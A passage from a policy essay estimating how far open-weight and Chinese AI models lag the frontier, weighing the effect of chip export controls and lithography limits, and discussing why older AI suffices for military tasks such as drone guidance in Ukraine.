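The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI combines benchmarks in a similar way but, as scaling01 explains, also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. In October 2025, Epoch reported that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B rated level with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

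In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those trials. This rule favors the open model, and when Epoch instead required it to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

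The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling behind. Four months is well inside the interval around the earlier estimate, and Epoch had also changed its method, averaging over days instead of over levels of ability.

Open models tend to be further behind on cyber tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of this lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and longer exercises in which they had to break into a simulated company network. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On a 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months,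 so the gap seemed to be narrowing.

Three months later, Epoch AI found that the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on its own cyber index. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened again. But AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In September, Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on judging from photographs how far someone had got with assembling IKEA furniture.

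In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that opened each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024, with DeepSeek's updated R1, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025, with Kimi K2.6. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

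Three eras are too few to establish a general rule, and the last figure depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2. A follower that matches the first model of an era can also still trail the frontier. By the time Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.7.

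A user who wants to run a model at home has to wait longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with those that fit on a single gaming card, the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The smaller models trailed by an average of 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index and about 7.4 months on graduate-level science questions, but 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

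Epoch assumed that the card also had to hold about 8,000 tokens of working memory, which left room for a model of roughly 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens before they finish. On Epoch's figures, storing that many tokens would cut the largest model that fits to about 25 billion parameters, so the lag for long reasoning tasks was probably greater. Mozilla's comparison from September 2026 is the nearest thing to an update, but it gives the gap in index points, which can't be converted into months without the index's history.

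### Chinese models against American ones

CAISI's evaluations are the longest official series on Chinese AI. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. How far the model trailed the frontier depended on the test. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% against 91.8%) and was almost level on general knowledge. But on fixing real software bugs it scored 56.2%, against 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was already almost six months old, so on that test it was at least about half a year behind.

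The most quoted estimate of the lag among officials and journalists, about eight months, comes from the May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. CAISI also fitted trend lines to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and the Chinese line trailed the American one by roughly eight months.

The next evaluation found a shorter lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model, whose weights were released on 16 June, level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. On cyber tasks alone, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That four-month lag agrees with AISI's result for short tasks.

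The measured lag fell from eight months to six in one spring, but GLM-5.2 was barely better than DeepSeek V4 Pro on most of their shared tests. Their scores were within about two percentage points of each other on everything except the hacking challenges, where GLM-5.2 led by 39% to 32%. This small improvement moved the matching American model from August to December because, when the frontier rises slowly for a few months, followers with similar scores can match American models released months apart.

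Kimi K3 then drew much more attention. The day after its launch, when the model already led the public ranking for building web pages, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. The testers asked models to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The assessment was preliminary and did not give the lag in months.

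All these figures compare the follower's present score with the frontier's past scores. Scaling01 also extended the Chinese trend line to forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview. It estimated March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, with a 90% range of about nine to 14 months. Epoch hadn't scored Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted its score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

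Moonshot may have beaten that forecast. Scaling01 rated Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, about seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. But the forecast and the result use different indexes, and Chinese models tend to do better on those from Artificial Analysis.

### Why the estimates disagree

The table gathers the main estimates. The lags for particular models date from their release, except where it says otherwise.

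| Comparison | Source | Follower and test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed | Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models since 2023, broad index | 3.5 months |
| Open and closed | Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models in 2026, broad index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Open and closed | AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed | Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
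| Open and closed | Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, broad index | 64 days (93 by 3 December) |
| Open and closed | Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, broad index | 175 days (177 by 3 December) |
| Open and closed | Epoch AI, August 2025 | Models on one gaming card, four tests | 6 to 12 months |
| Chinese and US | CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| Chinese and US | CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
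| Chinese and US | scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Chinese and US | scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, Epoch index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The two rows for Kimi K3 describe the same model on the same day, so the whole difference comes from the choice of index. Programming and agentic tasks, where Moonshot's models are strongest, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's index covers a broader set of tests, including very hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was also preliminary.

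Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, of which 24 tested vision or work as an agent and none tested cyber skills. V4 Pro was about two months behind the frontier by DeepSeek's own figures, but eight months behind by CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't have picked tests after seeing which ones made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the tests used questions that aren't public, and V4 Pro did poorly on both. On a test of translating programs from one language to another, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

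Private questions matter because a developer can train a model for a public test, sometimes by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. The model's score then rises by more than its usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their own set of benchmarks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, compared separate sets of public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the true gap would be closer to eight months.

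Some of that difference may come from the testing itself. Private testers often rent open models from outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy performs worse than the original. This can't explain much of CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. But small choices in testing still affect scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics tests until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

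The choice of dates can change the measured lag as much as the choice of tests. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model of similar ability, on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after the public release. The lag would be 238 days counting from the partner release and 280 counting from the first internal use.

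Followers also delay releasing their models, but usually for less time. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after the model's launch. American developers tend to spend longer on safety testing, and they sometimes withhold their strongest models from the public altogether. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are nothing new, since OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. This is a fair objection to the idea that release delays explain the recent narrowing of the gap, but public data still can't show how far ahead the best laboratories are today.

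Among models on general sale in 2026, open models seem to trail the frontier by about three to six months overall, and Chinese models by four to eight, with the longer lags on unfamiliar problems and long tasks. The overlap is expected because the same few Chinese models supply most of the evidence for both ranges.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A follower's disadvantage may grow even if its lag in months stays constant. Researchers sometimes describe a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose the frontier model can do 8-hour tasks and this length doubles every four months, about the pace that scaling01 gives for programming. A follower eight months behind is two doublings short, so it can do 2-hour tasks. A year later, the frontier model can do 64-hour tasks and the follower 16-hour ones. The lag is still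 eight months and the ratio is still four to one, but the difference has grown from 6 hours to 48.

Whether the gap matters depends on the work. The follower couldn't do a 10-hour job at first but now can, so it has caught up on that job. If the most valuable projects take 50 hours, only the leader can attempt them.

The ratio grows as well if progress speeds up. At one doubling every two months, an eight-month lag is four doublings, and the frontier model can do tasks 16 times as long. In general,

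gap in ability = rate of progress × lag,

where ability is on a scale like CAISI's, on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. If the frontier gains 25 points a month, an eight-month lag is worth 200 points, or three times the odds. At 50 points a month it is worth 400 points, or nine times the odds. A follower could even shorten its lag from eight months to six over the same period and end up with a larger gap, of 300 points.

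### What the lag would be without controls

None of these measurements shows what export controls have achieved, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. If the lag is eight months, the controls could have added nothing to it, or they could have added more than eight months if Chinese companies would otherwise have been ahead.

Skill, spending and priorities can evidently produce a six-month lag without export controls. Amazon can buy any chip on the market, yet on the same index and the same day its model, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier and Moonshot's was 93. This doesn't mean that chips are unimportant, because Amazon may have put less effort into Ergo than Moonshot put into its flagship, and the American companies with the best models mostly don't publish their weights.

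The formula for delay implies that a control that raised costs tenfold would add roughly 2.1 years if costs fell threefold a year and the budget stayed flat. No measured lag for the best Chinese models comes close to that. Either the controls have raised costs by much less than tenfold, or distillation, published methods and growing budgets have made up for most of the increase. The lag alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

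Better evidence would come from comparing companies that a rule affects to different degrees. The November 2026 limits on overseas data centres offer a chance to do this, because they should hurt start-ups that rent most of their chips more than companies that own large stocks. The estimate would be

effect = change in lag of the renters − change in lag of the owners.

If the renters' lag rose from six months to ten while the owners' rose from six to seven, the rule would have added about three months. Subtracting the owners' change removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a sudden advance at the frontier, but not influences that affected one group more. American companies tightened their defences against distillation at around the same time, and if the renters had relied more on distillation, some of those three months would be due to the defences. The rule would also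 slow the owners somewhat, which would make the estimate too low. Losing a cluster delays models that are months from release, so a comparison made this winter would be too early.

Comparing skills could also help, because a chip shortage should lengthen the lag most in skills that take a great deal of compute to train, and hardly at all in those that take little. The longer lags on cyber attacks and other long tasks fit that pattern, but they would also appear if Chinese developers had concentrated on popular public benchmarks. Testers would need private tests of both kinds of skill to distinguish between these explanations.

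The most direct evidence is in the companies' records, which would show the training runs they planned, the chips they couldn't get and how long each run had to wait. Very little of this is public. The closest public example is the anonymous account of Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5.

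## What controls on the frontier still hold back

A lag of four to eight months may still justify export controls, because the leader gains new capabilities while the follower catches up on old ones. The leader can therefore stay ahead for decades, even if it has each new capability to itself for only a few months.

### A lasting lead built from temporary ones

Krugman's *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979) describes a rich North that invents new products and a poorer South that can make a product only once the knowledge reaches it. The same model applies to a leader and a follower in AI.

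Let n be the number of technologies that exist and n_L the number that only the leader has. New technologies appear at rate i, so the leader adds i × n of them a year. Each one that the leader holds alone reaches the follower at rate t, so t × n_L of them spread each year. The leader's exclusive share, s = n_L / n, then changes at a yearly rate of

i − (i + t)s.

New inventions push the share up, while transfers and the growing total pull it down. It settles where the two balance, at

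s = i / (i + t).

Suppose i = 1 and t = 1, which means a technology takes a year on average to reach the follower. The leader alone then holds half of all technologies. If an export control halves t to 0.5, the average wait rises to two years and the leader's share rises to two thirds. Every technology still reaches the follower eventually, but the leader keeps the larger share to itself for as long as the control lasts.

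A six-month lag means t = 2 and a share of one third, if i is still 1. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under the latest restrictions. That would lower t to 1.33 and raise the share to 43%.

The lead depends just as much on i, the rate of invention. If the leader stopped inventing when its share was two thirds, and t stayed at 0.5, the share would fall to about 25% after two years and 9% after four. A control can slow invention if it costs the leader's companies money they would have spent on research. If i fell from 1 to 0.5 along with t, the share would go back to one half and the control would have achieved nothing. Controls on AI chips probably haven't had this effect, because the chips have been scarce and other customers usually buy the ones that Chinese customers can't.

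Krugman's model assumes that the South invents nothing, which is plainly untrue of Chinese AI companies. The model also gives every technology equal weight, so it can't show whether the technologies only the leader has include the capabilities that matter most.

### Having the model and having enough of it

Krugman's model also leaves out quantity. A follower may have an AI model as good as the leader's but too few chips to serve many users, run many agents or try many experiments.

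RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a flagship product as good as its rival's, but it can't make as many or develop as many other products at once. Training a frontier model takes only a fraction of the compute that a leading American company owns, so China can match individual models while having far less compute overall.

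Matching the leader's research makes the shortage worse elsewhere. Suppose the leader has G times as much compute as the follower. If the follower spends a share r of its compute on research and the leader spends the same amount, the ratio of what they have left is

(G − r) / (1 − r).

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China in compute at about nine to one. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else. If China needed 90% of its compute to keep up and the United States again matched that amount, it would have 81 times as much left.

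RAND describes the remaining compute as a supply of "virtual employees". If an AI agent can do a day's work, a country with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many agents in drug discovery, logistics or AI research. More efficient methods don't remove this advantage, because the leader can use them too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

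More compute also speeds up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, a laboratory has to roughly quadruple its compute to double its research speed. CNAS (2025) argues that the advantage reinforces itself because some of the extra experiments lead to more efficient models.

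There is some direct evidence that the quantity of chips has constrained China. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service after R1 became popular, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. Outside China, the only large deal announced for Huawei's AI chips was for 3,000 in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement.

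Other evidence points the other way. AI Frontiers also cites media reports that as many as 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, often in data centres that state-owned companies had built and run badly. Those companies would have gained more from better management than from more chips. Chinese open-weight models can also spread abroad without Chinese chips because they can run on American infrastructure, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. However, the data centre's owner can collect the fees, so this use does less to pay for the developer's next model.

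In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas objects to using national totals of compute. He argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for a single laboratory to match the American ones, and that it could already assemble a cluster of 100,000 chips, as large as those used for the biggest American training runs at the time. This is a good argument about training one model, but hospitals and factories would have to give up their share of the chips. Harithas also expects concentrating chips to fail eventually, because a frontier model may require millions of them by 2030.

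### How large the compute gap could become

Estimates of the gap between the United States and China in AI computing range from three times to more than thirty times, mostly because they measure different things. Harithas expected the United States to have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of 2025, but many of the American chips were much more powerful. RAND writes that the United States has "roughly 10 times" as much compute, but its chart shows the United States with 77% of the total and China with 12%, a ratio of 6.4. The writer Dan Wang puts the gap at seven times in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

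The highest figure covers only newly acquired compute. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if it exported no AI chips and all smuggling stopped. That ratio would fall below four if Nvidia could sell its B30A chip to China. A training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than one built from Nvidia's best chips.

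Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, projects the gap to 2030 between all the AI compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies. It considers two American policies. Under strict enforcement, the government blocks smuggling and remote access to chips abroad and withdraws H200 licences. Under a "transactional" approach, it lets Chinese companies rent American computing power, but only through the largest US cloud providers.

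Strict enforcement doubles the gap from 6 times to 12 in 2027. Under the transactional approach, the gap peaks at 7 times that year and then narrows. By 2030 the result also depends on how quickly China increases its own chip production:

| US policy | 2030 gap if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030 gap if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
| Transactional approach | 5 times | 3 times |

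Under strict enforcement and slow growth, Chinese companies have about 6% as much compute as the United States. Either faster domestic chip production or the more lenient, transactional American policy raises that to 20%, and the two together raise it to 33%. Either one alone would therefore undo most of what strict enforcement achieves.

The doubling in 2027 is a demanding assumption. If overseas data centres supply 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute, as Hutong Research estimates, losing all of it would widen a sixfold gap to only about 8.6 times. Doubling the gap would also require ending smuggling, withdrawing the H200 licences and building American data centres faster than China can add its own. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the smuggling allegations, to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, along with six other companies in Southeast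 Asia. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is somewhere between the two policies, partly because China could retaliate against strict enforcement.

Chinese chipmaking looks more likely to grow slowly than quickly, at least until 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through the end of the decade.

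### Why some technology is hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that advanced weapons have become harder to copy, despite globalisation and computer hacking, because they are so much more complex. Many scholars of international relations had assumed that followers have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy the leader's work without paying for the research.

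An engineer can often work out what each part of a machine with few parts does and make a similar part. In a modern fighter jet, the shape, engine, sensors and software all affect one another, so a small change to one may cause a failure elsewhere. Preventing such failures takes a lot of tacit knowledge, which stolen drawings don't contain.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at imitation. Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's answer, the J-20, followed in 2017, and the early ones flew with Russian engines. These are only two cases, and some of the difference in delay may come from the followers rather than the weapons, because Germany around 1900 was closer to Britain in industrial skill than China was to the United States when China started work on the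 J-20.

The Russian engines also illustrate a gap in the argument. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley replied that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy what it can't copy. He also observed that governments impose export controls because technical barriers aren't high enough on their own. Without the controls, private companies and other countries might sell the technology.

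Farley's objection shows that a control is strongest when a product is very hard to copy and every capable supplier refuses to sell it. It achieves little if the buyer can easily make the product or order it from another supplier.

Gilli and Gilli's argument matters little for AI models, because a finished model is a file that is easy to copy. It applies much better to the machines that make advanced chips.

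### Lithography, the hardest part to replace

The narrowest line that a lithography machine, which prints a chip's circuits, can make in a single exposure is roughly

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the printing process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the silicon, which raises the aperture to 1.35. If k is 0.3, they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, so with the same k they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

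EUV light is very hard to produce and control. The machine creates it by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Air and glass both absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Less than 1% of the energy from the light source reaches the silicon. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and its maker, ASML, relies on 5,100 suppliers (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*).

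In 2018 the United States began urging the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to SMIC. According to AI Frontiers, SMIC would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, and it might have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. The evidence for that ranking is weak, because Samsung and Intel have EUV machines and have still struggled to keep up with TSMC. But EUV machines would at least have let SMIC avoid many of the extra exposures that now slow its production and add defects.

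Export controls still limit how densely SMIC can pack transistors onto a chip. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

In June 2026, Low and colleagues used ASML's history to estimate when China could make its own chipmaking machines. They suggested the mid-2030s for commercial-scale production of immersion DUV machines and the late 2030s for EUV. The following month, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, with deliveries to major Chinese chipmakers planned for the same year. ASML's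 shares fell more than 7% in a day, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

The DUV forecast now looks too slow, though the news doesn't quite refute it. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the Chinese production target at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. The machines will also have to work reliably in a factory, which a delivery date doesn't show.

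China has a prototype EUV machine too, but as of August 2026 the machine had made no chips. Harithas cited reports that Huawei aimed to produce advanced chips with EUV in 2026 and mass-produce them in 2027, but that schedule has probably slipped. In October, after China publicised further progress, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still judged China far behind ASML.

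China may not have to copy ASML exactly. One Chinese project would produce EUV light from a beam of electrons, which could be more efficient than ASML's method of hitting tin with a laser. Harithas recalls that IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography in the 1980s because many experts wrongly thought ordinary optical methods were near their limit. An unexpected method could make ASML's machines less important. But it would need the same long process of finding suppliers, improving reliability and reducing defects, so it seems unlikely to change the compute gap much before 2030.

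### Can a short lead become permanent?

In Krugman's model, the leader has to keep inventing to stay ahead. Some people expect AI to change this by doing much of the research that leads to better AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. Leading laboratories already use models to write code and improve how chips run. Rhodium judges that models can't yet build their successors without human help, but may be getting close.

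Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the case for a decisive lead in AI. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and this cycle should speed up as models take over the research. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped large-scale distillation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicting that AI far beyond human ability would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

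Self-improvement alone would not make the lag longer. A follower that started six months later and went through the same stages at the same speed would stay six months behind, although the difference in ability could become enormous for a while. The lag grows if the follower also moves more slowly because it has less compute. If the leader works 1.9 times as fast as the follower, as in Parrack's estimate, research that takes the leader 12 months takes the follower almost 23, so a six-month lag grows to about 17 months.

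This calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Parrack points out that China could close much or all of the American lead almost overnight by distilling models, stealing their weights or copying secret methods, and that American laboratories aren't on course to protect themselves against a determined government. A decisive lead would therefore require much better security as well as more chips. The leader would also have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage, such as a military one, before the follower caught up.

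A lead of a few months in AI can be valuable. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A hostile government with the same model could have looked for flaws to attack instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview about seven months later.

Measured lags behind the frontier have not clearly lengthened, even though American laboratories use AI in their own research. This is evidence that the laboratories' advantage is not already compounding quickly. It could still start to compound once models do most of the research, and the measurements could miss the start because they don't cover unreleased models.

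Much of the disagreement over export controls is about how soon AI will have large effects. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, while SMIC is still catching up. If that is right, controls have to work for only a few years. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long term unless AI has a large effect soon.

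Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) accepted that a blockade might make sense if AI far beyond human ability were close, but said that progress had plateaued. That premise has failed, because Mythos Preview arrived two months later and better models have followed throughout the year. The article also warned that controls push American companies out of the largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones, and that concern remains.

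Nvidia's Jensen Huang shares that concern. He sees recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. He argues that selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American technology, while refusing to sell them speeds up the companies' move to Chinese alternatives. Chinese companies did buy the H20 eagerly, but Beijing limits American chips, so the United States can't keep China dependent simply by offering them. Graylin and Rosenwasser worry about losing the trust of other countries, which may avoid relying on American AI after the Anthropic order of June 2026.

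Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell freely to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks how widely a country adopts a technology matters more than who reaches the frontier first. Anthropic partly agrees, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and government. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge China dominant in connected devices and roughly level in AI models, but put the United States and its allies well ahead in semiconductors, cloud computing and digital services.

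Ding's emphasis on adoption weakens the case for protecting a lead of a few months in model quality, but not necessarily the case for controlling chips, because an economy that uses AI everywhere needs a great many of them. The number depends on the kind of work the AI does. AI Frontiers suggests that China would be better placed if most of the gains came from specialised tools, which may need less compute than the most capable general models.

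## Why older capability is often enough for military use

Every military task requires a certain level of performance, and an army that has reached it gains little on that task from a better model. A drone chasing a truck over the last few hundred metres has to recognise the truck and steer towards it. A model that could also prove theorems would be no better at this and would be too large to run on the drone.

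A follower can do a task once its best available model reaches the level the task requires. Later advances at the frontier matter only if that level has risen too.

### Tasks for small models and tasks for large ones

Computer vision, which lets a machine recognise objects in images, often needs no advanced chips to spot vehicles, steer a drone in its last seconds of flight or sort through hours of aerial footage. Bresnick (2026) makes this point in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* while arguing for stricter controls. Bresnick thinks advanced chips matter more for combining data from many sensors, running large language models and advising commanders.

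Translation needs a language model, but an older one is enough. By early 2025, a Ukrainian company, Griselda, was using AI to transcribe and analyse intercepted Russian conversations. Its founder estimated that this removed 99% of the human labour, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

Cyber operations benefit from better models, and the leading open-weight ones trail by four to seven months in this area. Planning for large numbers of AI agents probably benefits too, because mistakes build up over long tasks and running many agents takes many chips, but there is little public evidence from any battlefield. The best evidence on weapons design is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which compared the company's own models with Chinese open-weight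 ones.

| Task | Best Claude model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Find someone's home from a week of their posts (median error) | 20 km | 26 km |
| Find where a photograph was taken (median error) | 37 km | 385 km |
| Write software that steers a simulated drone into a parked, brightly coloured car (hits) | 80% | 15% |
| The same, over all nine settings, most of them harder (hits) | 20% | 1.6% |

On the first task, the models performed almost equally well, though Anthropic restricted their web searches and suspects that this hid a larger gap. When locating photographs, Kimi K3 had a typical error ten times that of the best Claude model. That error was still less than a quarter of the 1,714 km recorded for mid-ranking players of a geography game, though the comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures. Kimi K3 might be good enough for someone who only needs to know the region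 where a photograph was taken.

The drone results show a much wider gap, but they measure the ability to write guidance software, not to run it. Each model had to write the code from scratch and improve it over twelve simulated launches. Finished code of this kind runs on a small computer, and Ukrainian companies had such code in service before any of these models existed. A frontier model could reduce an army's need for scarce engineers, but an army that already has them can write the software without it.

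### AI in the war in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces mostly use AI programs that each do one task. Some search drone footage for vehicles, some identify approaching aircraft by their sound, and some find a drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images. The most important task is last-mile guidance. A pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the video feed, and the onboard computer then tracks the target and steers the drone into it.

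Once a drone has locked on to its target, it no longer needs contact with its pilot. This helps because radio jamming is strongest near the target. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, while drones can typically lock on from about a kilometre away.

One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. If each drone hits with probability p, the average number needed for one hit is

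drones per hit = 1 / p,

which falls from between five and ten to about 1.3. CSIS's own figures are similar: one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These numbers come largely from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the modules. A hit means only that the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", not that it strikes the weak point of a tank. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30% to 50% of the time, so they would gain less from the autonomous functions. But they are scarce, and a soldier can learn to use these functions in a day or less.

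The models are small. Ukraine's defence ministry found that several specialised models analysed footage more accurately than one general model. Developers build on free computer-vision software and retrain their models as Russian camouflage changes. The acoustic system, Zvook, uses listening stations that cost about $500 each. Its developers need about a week to collect enough recordings for it to recognise a new type of drone.

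Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it produced. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. It isn't clear whether Ukraine reached that share, but *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes such guidance as widespread. In spring 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

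Choosing a target without human help is harder, and in April 2026 the older models were not yet good enough for it. That month an officer in Ukraine's drone forces, quoted anonymously in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see.

### The computer in the wreckage

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Investigators found no antenna through which an operator could have controlled it. They believe an operator sent it towards the station and it then selected its final target itself, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. The Insider reported that the drone missed that target when it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it.

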